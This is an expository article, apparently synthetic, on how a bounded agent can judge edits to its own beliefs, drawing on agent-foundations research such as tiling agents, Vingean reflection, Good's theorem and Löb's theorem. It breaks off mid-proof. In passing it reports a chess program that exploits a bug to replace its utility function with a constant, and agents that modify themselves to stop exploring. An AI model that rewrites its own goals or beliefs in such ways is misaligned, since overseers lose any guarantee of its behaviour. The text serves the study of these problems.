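# How a bounded agent should judge changes to its own beliefs when it cannot foresee the result

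## What a belief edit is and why its result cannot be foreseen

Belief self-modification occurs when an agent deliberately changes its own beliefs or the procedures that produce them. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and uses them to choose actions, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A bounded agent has limited memory and time to think, like every agent that has ever existed. People change their own beliefs in modest ways, such as by deciding to trust a doctor's reading of a symptom over their own. A computer program with access to its source code could go much further and replace its whole method of reasoning.

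Such an agent must accept or reject the change using its current beliefs, and it usually cannot work out what it would believe afterwards. Philosophers study this problem in formal epistemology, which applies probability and logic to rational belief. The problem also arises in agent foundations, a younger field about how an idealised reasoner should think when it is itself part of the world it reasons about. Much of the work in agent foundations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

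### What the agent has to work with

A program that looks after an orchard might decide every evening whether to cover the trees against frost. Its *credence* in frost tonight, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.3. This credence depends on the program's *world model*, its picture of how things work. In this model, cold air pools in the valley, clear nights lose heat faster than cloudy ones, and the thermometer by the gate sometimes sticks. Formal work usually represents a world model as a collection of hypotheses, each with a credence. The *inference machinery* is everything that turns evidence and computation into credences. It includes the rule for revising beliefs on new data, the number of weather scenarios the program simulates before it stops, and any shortcuts it takes when time is short.

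To act, the program has to combine its credences with the stakes, and *expected utility* is the standard way to do so. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how good or bad it would be. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose that covering the trees costs 2 in labour and protects them completely, while a frost on bare trees destroys fruit worth 10. Covering has an expected utility of −2. Leaving the trees bare has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so the program covers them. It would leave them bare if its credence in frost were below 0.2, so changing that one stored number can determine whether the crop survives a frost.

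Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is a rule for an ideal agent. The online primer *Decision Theory FAQ* separates the study of what an agent with infinite computing power would choose from the study of how non-ideal agents can improve their decisions. Belief edits belong to the study of non-ideal agents, because an ideal agent would have no beliefs that needed editing.

### Learning and editing

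A *belief edit* is a deliberate change to an agent's credences, world model or inference machinery, other than learning by its existing rules. The orchard program can change its beliefs either by such learning or by a belief edit.

At dusk the thermometer shows 4 °C. According to the program's world model, this reading turns up on 60 per cent of the evenings that precede a frost and on 20 per cent of the others. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a credence on evidence, gives

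P(frost | reading) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

This is learning, because the credence has nearly doubled but the way the program updates its credences has not changed. Its numbers yesterday already implied a response to every possible thermometer reading.

Suppose instead that the program overwrites 0.3 with 0.05, perhaps to spare the labourers another night of handling the covers. No reading prompted the change and none of the program's rules produces the new figure, so this is a belief edit, and about the simplest one possible. The motive could be a good one, such as correcting forecasts that seem to run too high. If the program already has a rule for correcting forecasts against their record, applying that rule is learning. Otherwise the correction is an edit, even if it is sensible.

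Edits to the world model can be harder to notice. A program might need most of the night to work through 5,000 hypotheses about the valley's weather. To save time, it deletes the least likely ones, whose credences add up to one per cent. The remaining credences rise by about a hundredth of their value, and tonight's decision stays the same. But Bayes's rule multiplies the credence a hypothesis already has, and a deleted hypothesis has a credence of zero. If the true hypothesis was among those deleted, no later evidence, however many frosts it includes, can raise its credence again.

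*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its own environment, describes the guarantee that an agent loses through such a deletion. The starting credence of each hypothesis on a Bayesian reasoner's list limits how much worse the reasoner can predict than that hypothesis does. If a hypothesis starts at 1 in 10,000, the reasoner will assign the observed record at least one ten-thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it, however long the record grows. There is no such limit for a hypothesis with credence zero. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the agent's credences can swing back and forth forever, and events that it rates at 30 per cent may happen far more or less often than that.

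The most sweeping edit replaces the inference machinery. The program might swap its weather calculations for a neural network trained on the records of other orchards. Even if its stored hypotheses stayed the same, every credence it computed afterward could differ, both on tonight's frost and on questions it has never considered.

A change to an agent's beliefs is learning if it follows from the agent's existing rules and an edit if it doesn't, regardless of its size or whether it agrees with Bayes's rule. A program that discards unlikely hypotheses every Sunday because its rules require it is learning in this sense. If the program chose to adopt that rule, making that choice was the edit.

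An agent with unlimited resources would never have to make such a choice. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised a theoretical agent of this kind, AIXI, which starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and learns by ruling out any that its observations contradict. No computer can run AIXI. An agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, and cannot store even one complete and accurate description of it. Such an agent must be able to think of hypotheses it did not start with, and Bayes's rule provides no way to add them. So it seems that any bounded agent must sometimes edit its beliefs.

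### Why the agent cannot run the edit in advance

Before deciding whether to make an edit, an agent could try to compute what its *edited self*, the agent after the edit, would believe. This is a form of *self-prediction*, an agent's forecast of what it will believe or do, and it is difficult for largely unrelated reasons.

One obstacle is the amount of computation needed to preview an edit's result. In general, the only way to find out exactly what a reasoning procedure will conclude is to run it. If the replacement routine needs an hour to produce a forecast, an exact preview of that forecast also takes an hour. The routine's forecasts also depend on the readings it will have seen by then, and ten possible readings a night for thirty nights make 10³⁰ different sequences. The agent also can't keep a complete working model of itself. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include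 the agent and the model itself, so it would have to be as large as the agent. "An agent can't fit inside its own head", Demski and Garrabrant write. Edits that reduce the computation the agent needs are a partial exception. The old orchard program has enough computing time to test its pruned version on a handful of evenings, but it will then know the results only for those evenings.

A prediction can also fail because somebody acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map drawn beforehand can be accurate. An edited self is in the builders' position because it inherits the agent's memories, including the forecast.

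Let x be the credence in frost that the agent predicts its edited self will have, and let f(x) be the credence that the edited self forms once it remembers the prediction. The prediction is accurate only if f(x) = x. Suppose that the edited self distrusts its predecessor and adopts a credence of 0.9 if the prediction was below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Then no value of x satisfies the equation, so every prediction is wrong. If instead f(x) = 1 − x, only a prediction of 0.5 is accurate, and if f is any continuous function, at least one prediction is accurate. A similar problem arises in rock-paper-scissors, where two players who could predict each other would keep switching moves. Game theory solves it by having each player choose every move with probability one third. Mathematicians have extended this method to agents that reason about one another in general, though Demski and Garrabrant note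 that the resulting models need unlimited processing power.

An accurate self-prediction may also be of very little use. If the edited self adopts whatever credence its predecessor predicted, then f(x) = x for every x, and the program can predict its own beliefs perfectly without knowing anything about frost.

An agent can also know too much about itself to judge an edit. To weigh the edit, it compares what it expects if it accepts with what it expects if it refuses. If it is already certain that it will refuse, it gives acceptance a probability of zero. The usual formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero, so the comparison is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant show that this problem arises for actions in general.

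Finally, if the agent could foresee the conclusions of a better reasoner, it would not need to become one. If the replacement routine is a better forecaster than the program, and the program could tell in advance that the routine would return 0.07 tonight, it could adopt 0.07 at once and leave its code unchanged. A program that could do this on every question would already be as good a forecaster as the routine. This argument applies only to edits that improve the quality of the reasoning, not to those that make it faster, such as pruning hypotheses to save time. Someone who can multiply long numbers on paper can work out what a calculator will show, but still has good reason to want the calculator.

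Better hardware would make simulation cheaper. It would not rescue a forecast that the edited self is going to read and defeat.

### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

Someone can know a good deal about a reasoner without being able to predict its conclusions. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue played better chess than its programmers, so they could not foresee its moves. But they knew that it searched through possible continuations of the game and steered towards positions it rated highly, which gave them good grounds to expect that it would play to win.

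The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that a person with enough time could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its calculations on paper. This is correct, and it shows that the principle concerns agents whose time is limited. But the person would not have foreseen the moves in a useful sense, because he would be repeating Deep Blue's calculations so slowly that the game would be over long before he finished.

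*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a capable reasoner will do next but fairly sure how things will turn out. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish this from plain ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5 per cent, and over many moves her probabilities will match the frequencies. Another machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using her probabilities. On any given turn she would make the same forecast for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

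She should also react to surprising moves in opposite ways, depending on her opponent. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect to do worse than before. Its search rated that move above all the others, including the one she thought best, so it has probably found something she missed. When RandomBlue makes the same move, she should expect to do better, because the move was drawn by lottery and is probably bad.

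The orchard program could face the same contrast between two replacement routines. One computes a credence from ten years of local records. The other draws a number at random from the program's forecast of what the first routine will return, so the program's forecast of tonight's output is the same for both. If the first routine returns 0.02, the program has reason to think that the records contain something it had overlooked, but 0.02 from the random draw is no evidence about frost. A forecast of an edit's outputs is therefore not enough to justify the edit, and the program also has to consider how the new routine produces them.

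*Vingean reflection* is reasoning from a thinker's general properties when one cannot predict its exact conclusions. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), use the term for an agent's reasoning about its own future versions, which has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. Everyday planning involves some of the same reasoning. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver chooses a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and trusts a later self to manage the details.

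An agent cannot foresee the result even of thinking a little longer. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) considers a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player cannot know what the minute will bring, because knowing would mean having had the thoughts already. But a player who expected to spend the minute trying to lose would not take it. A player who keeps thinking therefore relies on a general belief about what their thinking will aim to achieve. An agent judging a belief edit needs the same kind of belief about machinery that has not yet run.

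### Why the successor's actions stay inside quantifiers

The formal study of the problem grew out of work on *tiling*, in which an agent's properties persist because the agent does not want to change them in its later selves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Under a rule followed in this tradition, an agent arguing for its successor may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every" or "there is some".

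The rule is easiest to see in a pair of arguments for the same edit. The orchard program might reason: "On Monday the edited self will cover the trees, which will be right; on Tuesday it will leave them bare, which will also be right." This argument names the actions, so the program has to know them, and it is back with the cost of simulation. Or the program might reason: "Whatever the edited self does, it will have checked that doing so keeps the expected loss below the limit." In symbols, with G for the goal,

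for every action a: if the successor does a, then the successor has checked that a achieves G.

The sentence includes no particular action. The program can establish that the sentence is true by examining the edited self's design, much as Deep Blue's programmers could examine its search procedure.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating to a successor demands more of an agent than approving a single action. The agent has to affirm that any judgement the successor might make is correct, rather than endorse just one. It also has to infer "action a achieves goal G" from "the successor has checked that action a achieves goal G", which assumes that the checking is reliable. If the checking consists of proof in the agent's own logical system, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to this inference.

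*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, even without the rule, one kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This agent chooses its whole policy, a complete table of responses to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The paper assumes that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another behaves identically without it, so the two have the same expected utility.

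The proof is sound and takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because one decision-maker never relies on another. Instead, a single computation settles everything in advance by comparing every policy. With two possible actions and a hundred possible observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, more than 10³⁰. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when a situation arrives, so its earlier self needs grounds for trusting thinking that has not yet happened.

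### Logical omniscience

Classical Bayesian theory does not allow for such grounds. It assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent can be unsure which card is on top of a shuffled pack, but not whether some 300-digit number is prime, because the answer follows from arithmetic it already accepts.

A routine's output on given data also follows from the code and the data, both of which the agent may already know. An omniscient agent that has read the code can be unsure what data will come in, but it knows what the routine would conclude from any data. It has no use for the thought "I do not know what this routine will conclude, but I expect it to be right." Demski and Garrabrant say that, on the classical picture, knowing that one's future actions will be rational amounts to knowing the particular optimal policy they will follow.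 Likewise, the opponent of Deep Blue and RandomBlue can hold identical forecasts for every move and different forecasts for the game only because, as Arbital notes, she lacks the computing resources to map out all the sequences of moves that her forecasts imply.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, and that expected utility maximisation does not reflect this (abstract, printed in full in MIRI's announcement, *New report*). Their paper therefore reviews models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They regard proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, though they do not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

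It is hard to drop omniscience and keep the rest of Bayesian theory, because a bounded agent then needs credences about what follows from its beliefs as well as about the outside world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat assigning these credences as a separate research problem, called logical uncertainty. The difficulty goes back to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent might start from an inconsistent distribution and treat each theorem it proves as evidence, but Demski and Garrabrant report that its credences then oscillate wildly as it proves more theorems.

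The usual argument for Bayesian updating is also weaker for a bounded agent. According to this argument, an agent that violates the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But only an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can recognise every such set, so a rival who has worked out more of those consequences can still take a bounded agent's money. The same argument was the main explanation of how an agent stays a single agent over time, so an agent that edits its own beliefs has lost the assurance that its actions on Monday won't conflict with its actions on Tuesday.

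### Judging beliefs rather than actions

Deep Blue's programmers knew what counted as winning, an advantage that an agent editing its beliefs lacks. The rules of chess define checkmate, anyone can recognise it on the board, and no change to the program's search could alter it. Similarly, an agent that builds a successor for some job can judge the successor's actions by a fixed measure, such as the amount of fruit saved.

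Beliefs are meant to match the facts, so an edit to them has to be judged by the accuracy of the credences it produces. The agent can check those credences only against its own world model, which is what the edit changes. When the orchard program considers lowering its credence in frost from 0.3 to 0.05, the only estimate it can use to assess the new figure is 0.3, the one it proposes to discard. If 0.3 was badly wrong, the assessment will be wrong too.

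The contrast between actions and beliefs is only partial, because an agent also needs a world model to forecast whether an action serves its goal. Still, a fixed goal lets the agent and its successor agree on what would count as success. A frost forecast can be checked the next morning, and a run of such checks can expose a bad credence. But the checks come after the decision to edit, and they do little to test hypotheses about rare events, such as a freeze that strikes once in fifty years. The agent also has to interpret any corrective evidence through its world model, so a program that has deleted the hypothesis that its thermometer sticks will mistake a stuck reading for mild weather.

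Searching for good edits may make the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent's starting credences can anticipate the faults of proposals that have been highly optimised to look good by those same credences. An orchard program that searches thousands of candidate edits for the one its world model rates highest will tend to pick edits that rate highly because the model is mistaken. Repeated choices of this kind may lead to drift, a large overall change made up of small edits that the program approved one at a time.

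Formal models can avoid this difficulty by not letting the agent edit its beliefs. In the model Demski and colleagues use, a self-modifying action rewrites entries in the agent's policy, but every expected value comes from a single fixed probability distribution. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) describes an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy that will make its next choice. The agent's power to modify itself is otherwise unlimited, but the paper assumes that its beliefs are "modification-independent", meaning that they depend on what the agent has done and perceived in the world, and not on the changes it has made to itself. Results proved under that assumption cover changes to how the agent acts but not to what it believes.

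## Judging an edit by the beliefs one already holds

The simplest rule for belief edits treats an edit like any other action. The agent forecasts how its edited self would behave and scores that behaviour with the credences and utilities it has now. In symbols, summing over every state of the world s and every action a,

V(edit) = Σ P(s) × P(edited self does a | s) × U(a, s)

P and U belong to the pre-edit agent. The edited self's credences matter only through the actions they would lead to. The agent accepts the edit if V(edit) is higher than the expected utility of staying as it is.

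### A controller at a dam

A program controls the gates of a dam above a town. Its credence in a flood tonight is 0.1. Opening the gates wastes stored water, a loss of 1, but prevents a loss of 20 if the flood comes. Opening them is worth −1 and keeping them shut is worth 0.1 × (−20) = −2, so the program opens them. It would keep them shut only if its credence fell below 0.05.

Suppose an engineer proposes setting the credence to 0. After the edit, the controller would keep the gates shut to avoid wasting water. By the controller's present credences, that behaviour is worth −2, compared with −1 without the edit, so the controller refuses the edit.

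A second proposal replaces the flood calculation with a new routine, which reports either "flood" or "no flood". The report is correct with probability r whether or not a flood is coming, and the edited self obeys it. On a flood night, the edited self opens the gates with probability r and loses 20 otherwise. On a dry night, it wastes water with probability 1 − r. The edit is therefore worth

0.1 × [−r − 20(1 − r)] + 0.9 × [−(1 − r)] = −2.9 + 2.8r

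This expected utility exceeds −1 when r is above 1.9/2.8, or about 0.68. At r = 0.9 it is −0.38, so the controller accepts the edit even though it cannot tell what tonight's report will be. If the controller is unsure of r, it can use its average estimate, because expected utility is linear in r. For example, even odds between r = 0.5 and r = 1 give an average of 0.75 and an expected utility of −0.8.

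The controller needs separate estimates of the routine's accuracy on flood nights and on dry nights, because overall accuracy can mislead. A routine that always reports "no flood" is correct on 90 per cent of nights, yet obeying it is worth −2, the same as setting the credence to 0, because all its errors fall on flood nights, when an error is worth −20.

### Present utilities and future ones

A closely related rule appears in work on agents that rewrite their own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied two models of self-modifying agents. In the first, which *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* later borrowed, the agent chooses its next policy. In the second, it chooses its next utility function. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways such an agent could evaluate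 its future.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible score. The program would then have no reason to play good chess, but they prove that the replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent.

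An *ignorant* agent judges a modification by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions afterwards. It therefore gives a harmful modification the same value as no modification, and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future using the policy it would have after the modification. A realistic chess program, for example, leaves its utility function unchanged because it foresees that its modified successor would win fewer games.

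By Theorem 16 of the paper, if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. If an agent that has acted optimally so far considers a successor that would respond badly to some observation, the bad response lowers the expected value of adopting that successor, because the agent's belief gives every possible observation a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore chooses a different successor. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own actions lead to. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an optimal agent does not modify itself if it changes policy only for a strict improvement, a condition that Everitt and colleagues dropped.

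The same three methods apply to the proposal to set the flood credence to 0. By the edited self's credences, shutting the gates has an expected utility of 0 × −20 = 0, which is better than the −1 for opening them, so a controller using those credences would approve the edit. A controller that ignored the edit's effect on its behaviour would expect to keep opening the gates, at −1 either way, and would be indifferent. Only a controller using the realistic method would score the edit at −2 and reject it. The rule for belief edits extends the realistic method from utilities to credences.

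Theorem 16 does not extend to changes in belief, because the policy model holds the agent's belief fixed. The theorem also assumes that the agent already responds to everything it might observe in the way that is optimal according to that belief, so the agent has no use for better inference machinery. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* shows that, even for policies, the guarantee fails once the agent chooses slightly worse than optimally.

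### Free evidence

The dam controller could also use the new routine without editing itself. It could read each report, revise its credence in a flood by Bayes's rule and then decide about the gates. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence of this kind never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

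The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each possible result e. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them. The first agent could always choose the same action whatever the result, so its best plan is at least as good:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

At r = 0.9, a "flood" report raises the controller's credence to 0.5 and it opens the gates. A "no flood" report lowers the credence to about 0.012 and it keeps them shut. This plan is worth −0.38, the same as obeying the routine. At lower reliabilities the two come apart:

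| Reliability r | Obeying the report | Weighing it by Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.62 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | −1.22 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At r = 0.6, a "no flood" report lowers the credence only to 0.07, which is still above 0.05, so a controller that weighs the report opens the gates anyway. At r = 0.1, the routine is nearly always wrong, and a controller that knows this can do the opposite of what it reports. The edited self would obey it and flood the town. Ahmed and Salow, discussing work by John Geanakoplos in *Don't Look Now*, note that free evidence can be harmful when an agent handles information badly, such as by taking a signal at face value, forgetting, or thinking wishfully.

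As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, Good's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should then avoid even a free experiment. A belief edit that changes an agent's updating rule could have the same effect, and Good's theorem does not cover that case.

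The observation also must not change what is at stake. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms describes, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Pruss (2026) gives the example of starting a car before making a wager, which can burn petrol worth more than the information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

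An agent can follow Bayes's rule and still do badly by looking. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance fixes the direction only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent's credence in "even" becomes two thirds, although the true number is odd. A glance favours the wrong answer in this way at every position. If the agent can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar when it wins, it will buy the losing bet every time it looks. The example assumes that an agent can be unable to tell exactly what evidence it has received, which some philosophers deny. If they are wrong, an edit to how an agent reads its sensors could introduce this fault without changing its use of Bayes's rule.

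Good's result holds well beyond neat experiments. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms went further and showed that the source of the change doesn't matter, so that a spell of hard thinking can count as learning. It is enough that the agent will act on its later credences and that its present ones satisfy

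P(q | my later credences are p*) = p*(q)

for every claim q. On the supposition that it will come to have the credences p*, the agent must already agree with them. Setting the flood credence to 0 fails this test, because the controller's credence in a flood, given that its edited self has credence 0, is still 0.1.

The new routine also fails Skyrms's condition if the edited self treats each report as certain. At r = 0.9, the controller's credence in a flood given a "flood" report is 0.5, while the edited self's would be 1. The edit still raises the controller's expected utility from −1 to −0.38. Meeting Skyrms's condition is thus enough to justify an edit for any decision, but this decision doesn't require it. Philosophers have proposed a weaker condition, total trust, which requires only that the agent expect the new credences to lead to decisions at least as good as any fixed choice of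 its own.

### The circularity objection

Every calculation so far has relied on the controller's present credences, which may be wrong. Suppose that floods come on one night in ten but the controller's credence is 0.01. It keeps the gates shut and expects to lose 0.2. An engineer proposes to correct the credence to 0.1, which would lead the controller to open the gates and lose 1. By its present credence, that is five times the expected loss from keeping them shut, and the gap would be wider if the credence were even lower. The controller therefore refuses the correction, although at the true frequency it would reduce the expected loss from 2 to 1.

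A controller with a faulty model can also approve an edit that adds another fault. Suppose its flood credence of 0.1 is correct, but it believes that a routine is 90 per cent reliable when the routine's reports are no better than coin tosses. The controller expects −0.38 from the edit but gets −1.5 on average, worse than the −1 it had before. In both cases the controller followed the rule exactly.

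One reply is that an agent's beliefs do not all rest on the same evidence. The controller with credence 0.01 refuses the corrected number, but it may still accept a better routine. It values a routine with reliability r at −1.19 + 1.18r. At r = 0.9 this is about −0.13, better than the −0.2 it expects now. Its fault has raised the reliability it requires from 0.68 to about 0.84, but it can still accept a routine that exceeds this threshold. This works because the controller's estimate of the routine's reliability doesn't depend on its credence in floods. The reply would fail if a single broken river gauge produced both the flood credence and the records used to score the routine, because one fault would then corrupt both estimates.

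Another reply is to judge prediction models by their track records. Hibbard observed that his proof seems to rule out an agent ever improving its predictions, since the agent would judge every replacement for its prediction model by the current model's forecasts. He answers that the agent should choose the model q with the highest P(history | q) × P(q), where history is the agent's own history and P(q) is the weight it gave q before seeing the data.

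Suppose the controller's records cover fifty nights, five of them with floods. This record is about 1,400 times as probable under a model with a flood credence of 0.1 as under one with a credence of 0.01. Even if the controller initially considered the 0.01 model a hundred times as probable as the 0.1 model, the 0.1 model is now about fourteen times as probable. This comparison doesn't use the forecast that made the correction look bad.

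In Hibbard's framework, revising the prediction model is part of the agent's definition, not an action it chooses, so it counts as learning rather than editing. Track records therefore help most when the agent already has a rule for comparing models against its history and both models make predictions about events it has recorded. They cannot by themselves justify changing the comparison rule. They also help little if the agent's beliefs keep it from collecting evidence that would count against those beliefs.

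Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed an extreme case of this last problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. They gave it a *dogmatic prior*, starting credences that favour the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's other hypotheses combined, so no observation can change the agent's credence in it.

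The construction has a parameter ε, which can be as small as one likes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the agent's credence in the hypothesis stays at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. The agent has not deleted any hypothesis, and it can give the true one positive credence the whole time. A dam controller convinced that opening the gates will crack the dam is in a similar position. It has never opened the gates, so the lack of cracks in its record is not evidence about whether opening them is safe.

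Agents that model themselves as part of their environment face a further version of the trap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that such an agent can treat its own departure from a policy as strong evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards. The usual remedy is to make an agent explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse than its best option, but the paper leaves adapting existing exploration methods to these agents to future work. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploring usually lowers expected utility by the agent's present beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

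The objection therefore applies only to some errors. An agent that judges edits by its present beliefs can still discover an error if some of its evidence is independent of that error. It lacks this safeguard when the error determines which evidence it gathers or how it interprets all of its evidence.

### Estimating the risk of a bad edit

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no proof can rule out such failures for an agent in the physical world. His earlier result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly and that the environment can affect it only through its observations. A real agent can only approximate the maximum, and its surroundings can damage or alter its hardware. Hibbard instead proposes estimating the probability that an agent will violate its *design intention*, meaning what its designers built it to do, and looking for ways to make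 that probability small.

Hibbard suggests keeping an agent from acting until its estimated errors are within a preset threshold. If the agent later finds a more efficient algorithm but cannot prove it correct, it can test the algorithm on sample inputs to establish, with a preset probability, that it is correct. The agent would also learn from experience how much extra computing power tends to improve its results. Hibbard cites a finding that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches, so one can predict the strength of an improved program before building it, without predicting any of its moves.

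Minimising the risk of violation can conflict with maximising expected utility. Suppose the design intention is that the dam's gates should be open whenever a flood arrives. The controller with credence 0.1 opens them every night, so it never violates the intention. With the new routine at r = 0.9, the probability that a flood arrives while the gates are shut is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the risk of violation may not exceed 0.005, the controller must refuse the routine, even though accepting it would raise its expected utility from −1 to −0.38.

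The estimate also comes from the agent's own model. Hibbard acknowledges that this model limits how accurately the agent can satisfy its design intention, and that anything the agent infers from observations depends on arbitrary starting probabilities. A controller that wrongly put the probability of a flood at 0.01 would estimate the risk from the same routine at 0.001 and accept it, because that is below the limit of 0.005.

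## Why an agent that demands proof cannot approve its own reasoning

Hibbard proposes that an agent estimate the risk of an edit. An agent could instead accept an edit only after proving that it is safe. Proof has an advantage over estimates when an agent expects to edit itself many times. If each of a million edits carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the agent has only about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. If it proves from true axioms that each edit is safe, there is no such risk, however many edits it makes. But mathematical logic limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, and this limit applies even to its first edit.

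### An agent that acts only on proof

In their paper on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that reasons in a formal *theory* T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The agent uses proof in place of credence, and relies on a statement if and only if it has a proof of it.

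Consider a program that sets the signals on a railway. Its theory T contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, along with axioms about the layout of the track and the movement of trains. Its goal G is that no two trains collide. The program takes an action b only if

T proves: if the program does b, then G.

To turn signal 12 green, for example, the agent might prove that the track beyond is empty and that every other signal leading onto that track is red. When it finds no proof, it leaves the signals at red, which is safe.

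Now suppose the program could hand over to a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Handing over is also an action, so the program needs a proof that it leads to G. Since it can't foresee the successor's actions, it has to argue about all of them together:

1. The successor will do b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. So, for any b that the successor does, T proves that b leads to G.
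3. So b does lead to G.
4. So there will be no collision, whatever the successor does.

The program can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's code, and line 2 follows at once. Line 3 needs a general principle that whatever T proves about actions is true. T can at least express this principle, because Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as whole numbers, so that a theory about numbers can also describe its own proofs. With Prov(φ) for "φ has a proof in T", the program needs, for every action b,

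Prov(b leads to G) → (b leads to G).

A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and each statement of the form Prov(φ) → φ expresses the soundness of T for one φ. The designers presumably believe all of these statements, since they chose T, but the program cannot prove the ones it needs.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can list:

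If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can show that a proof of φ would be reliable only when it can prove φ anyway.

Löb's argument uses a relative of the paradoxical sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Gödel's coding makes it possible to write a sentence L that amounts to "If this sentence has a proof in T, then φ". T proves the equivalence

L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ).

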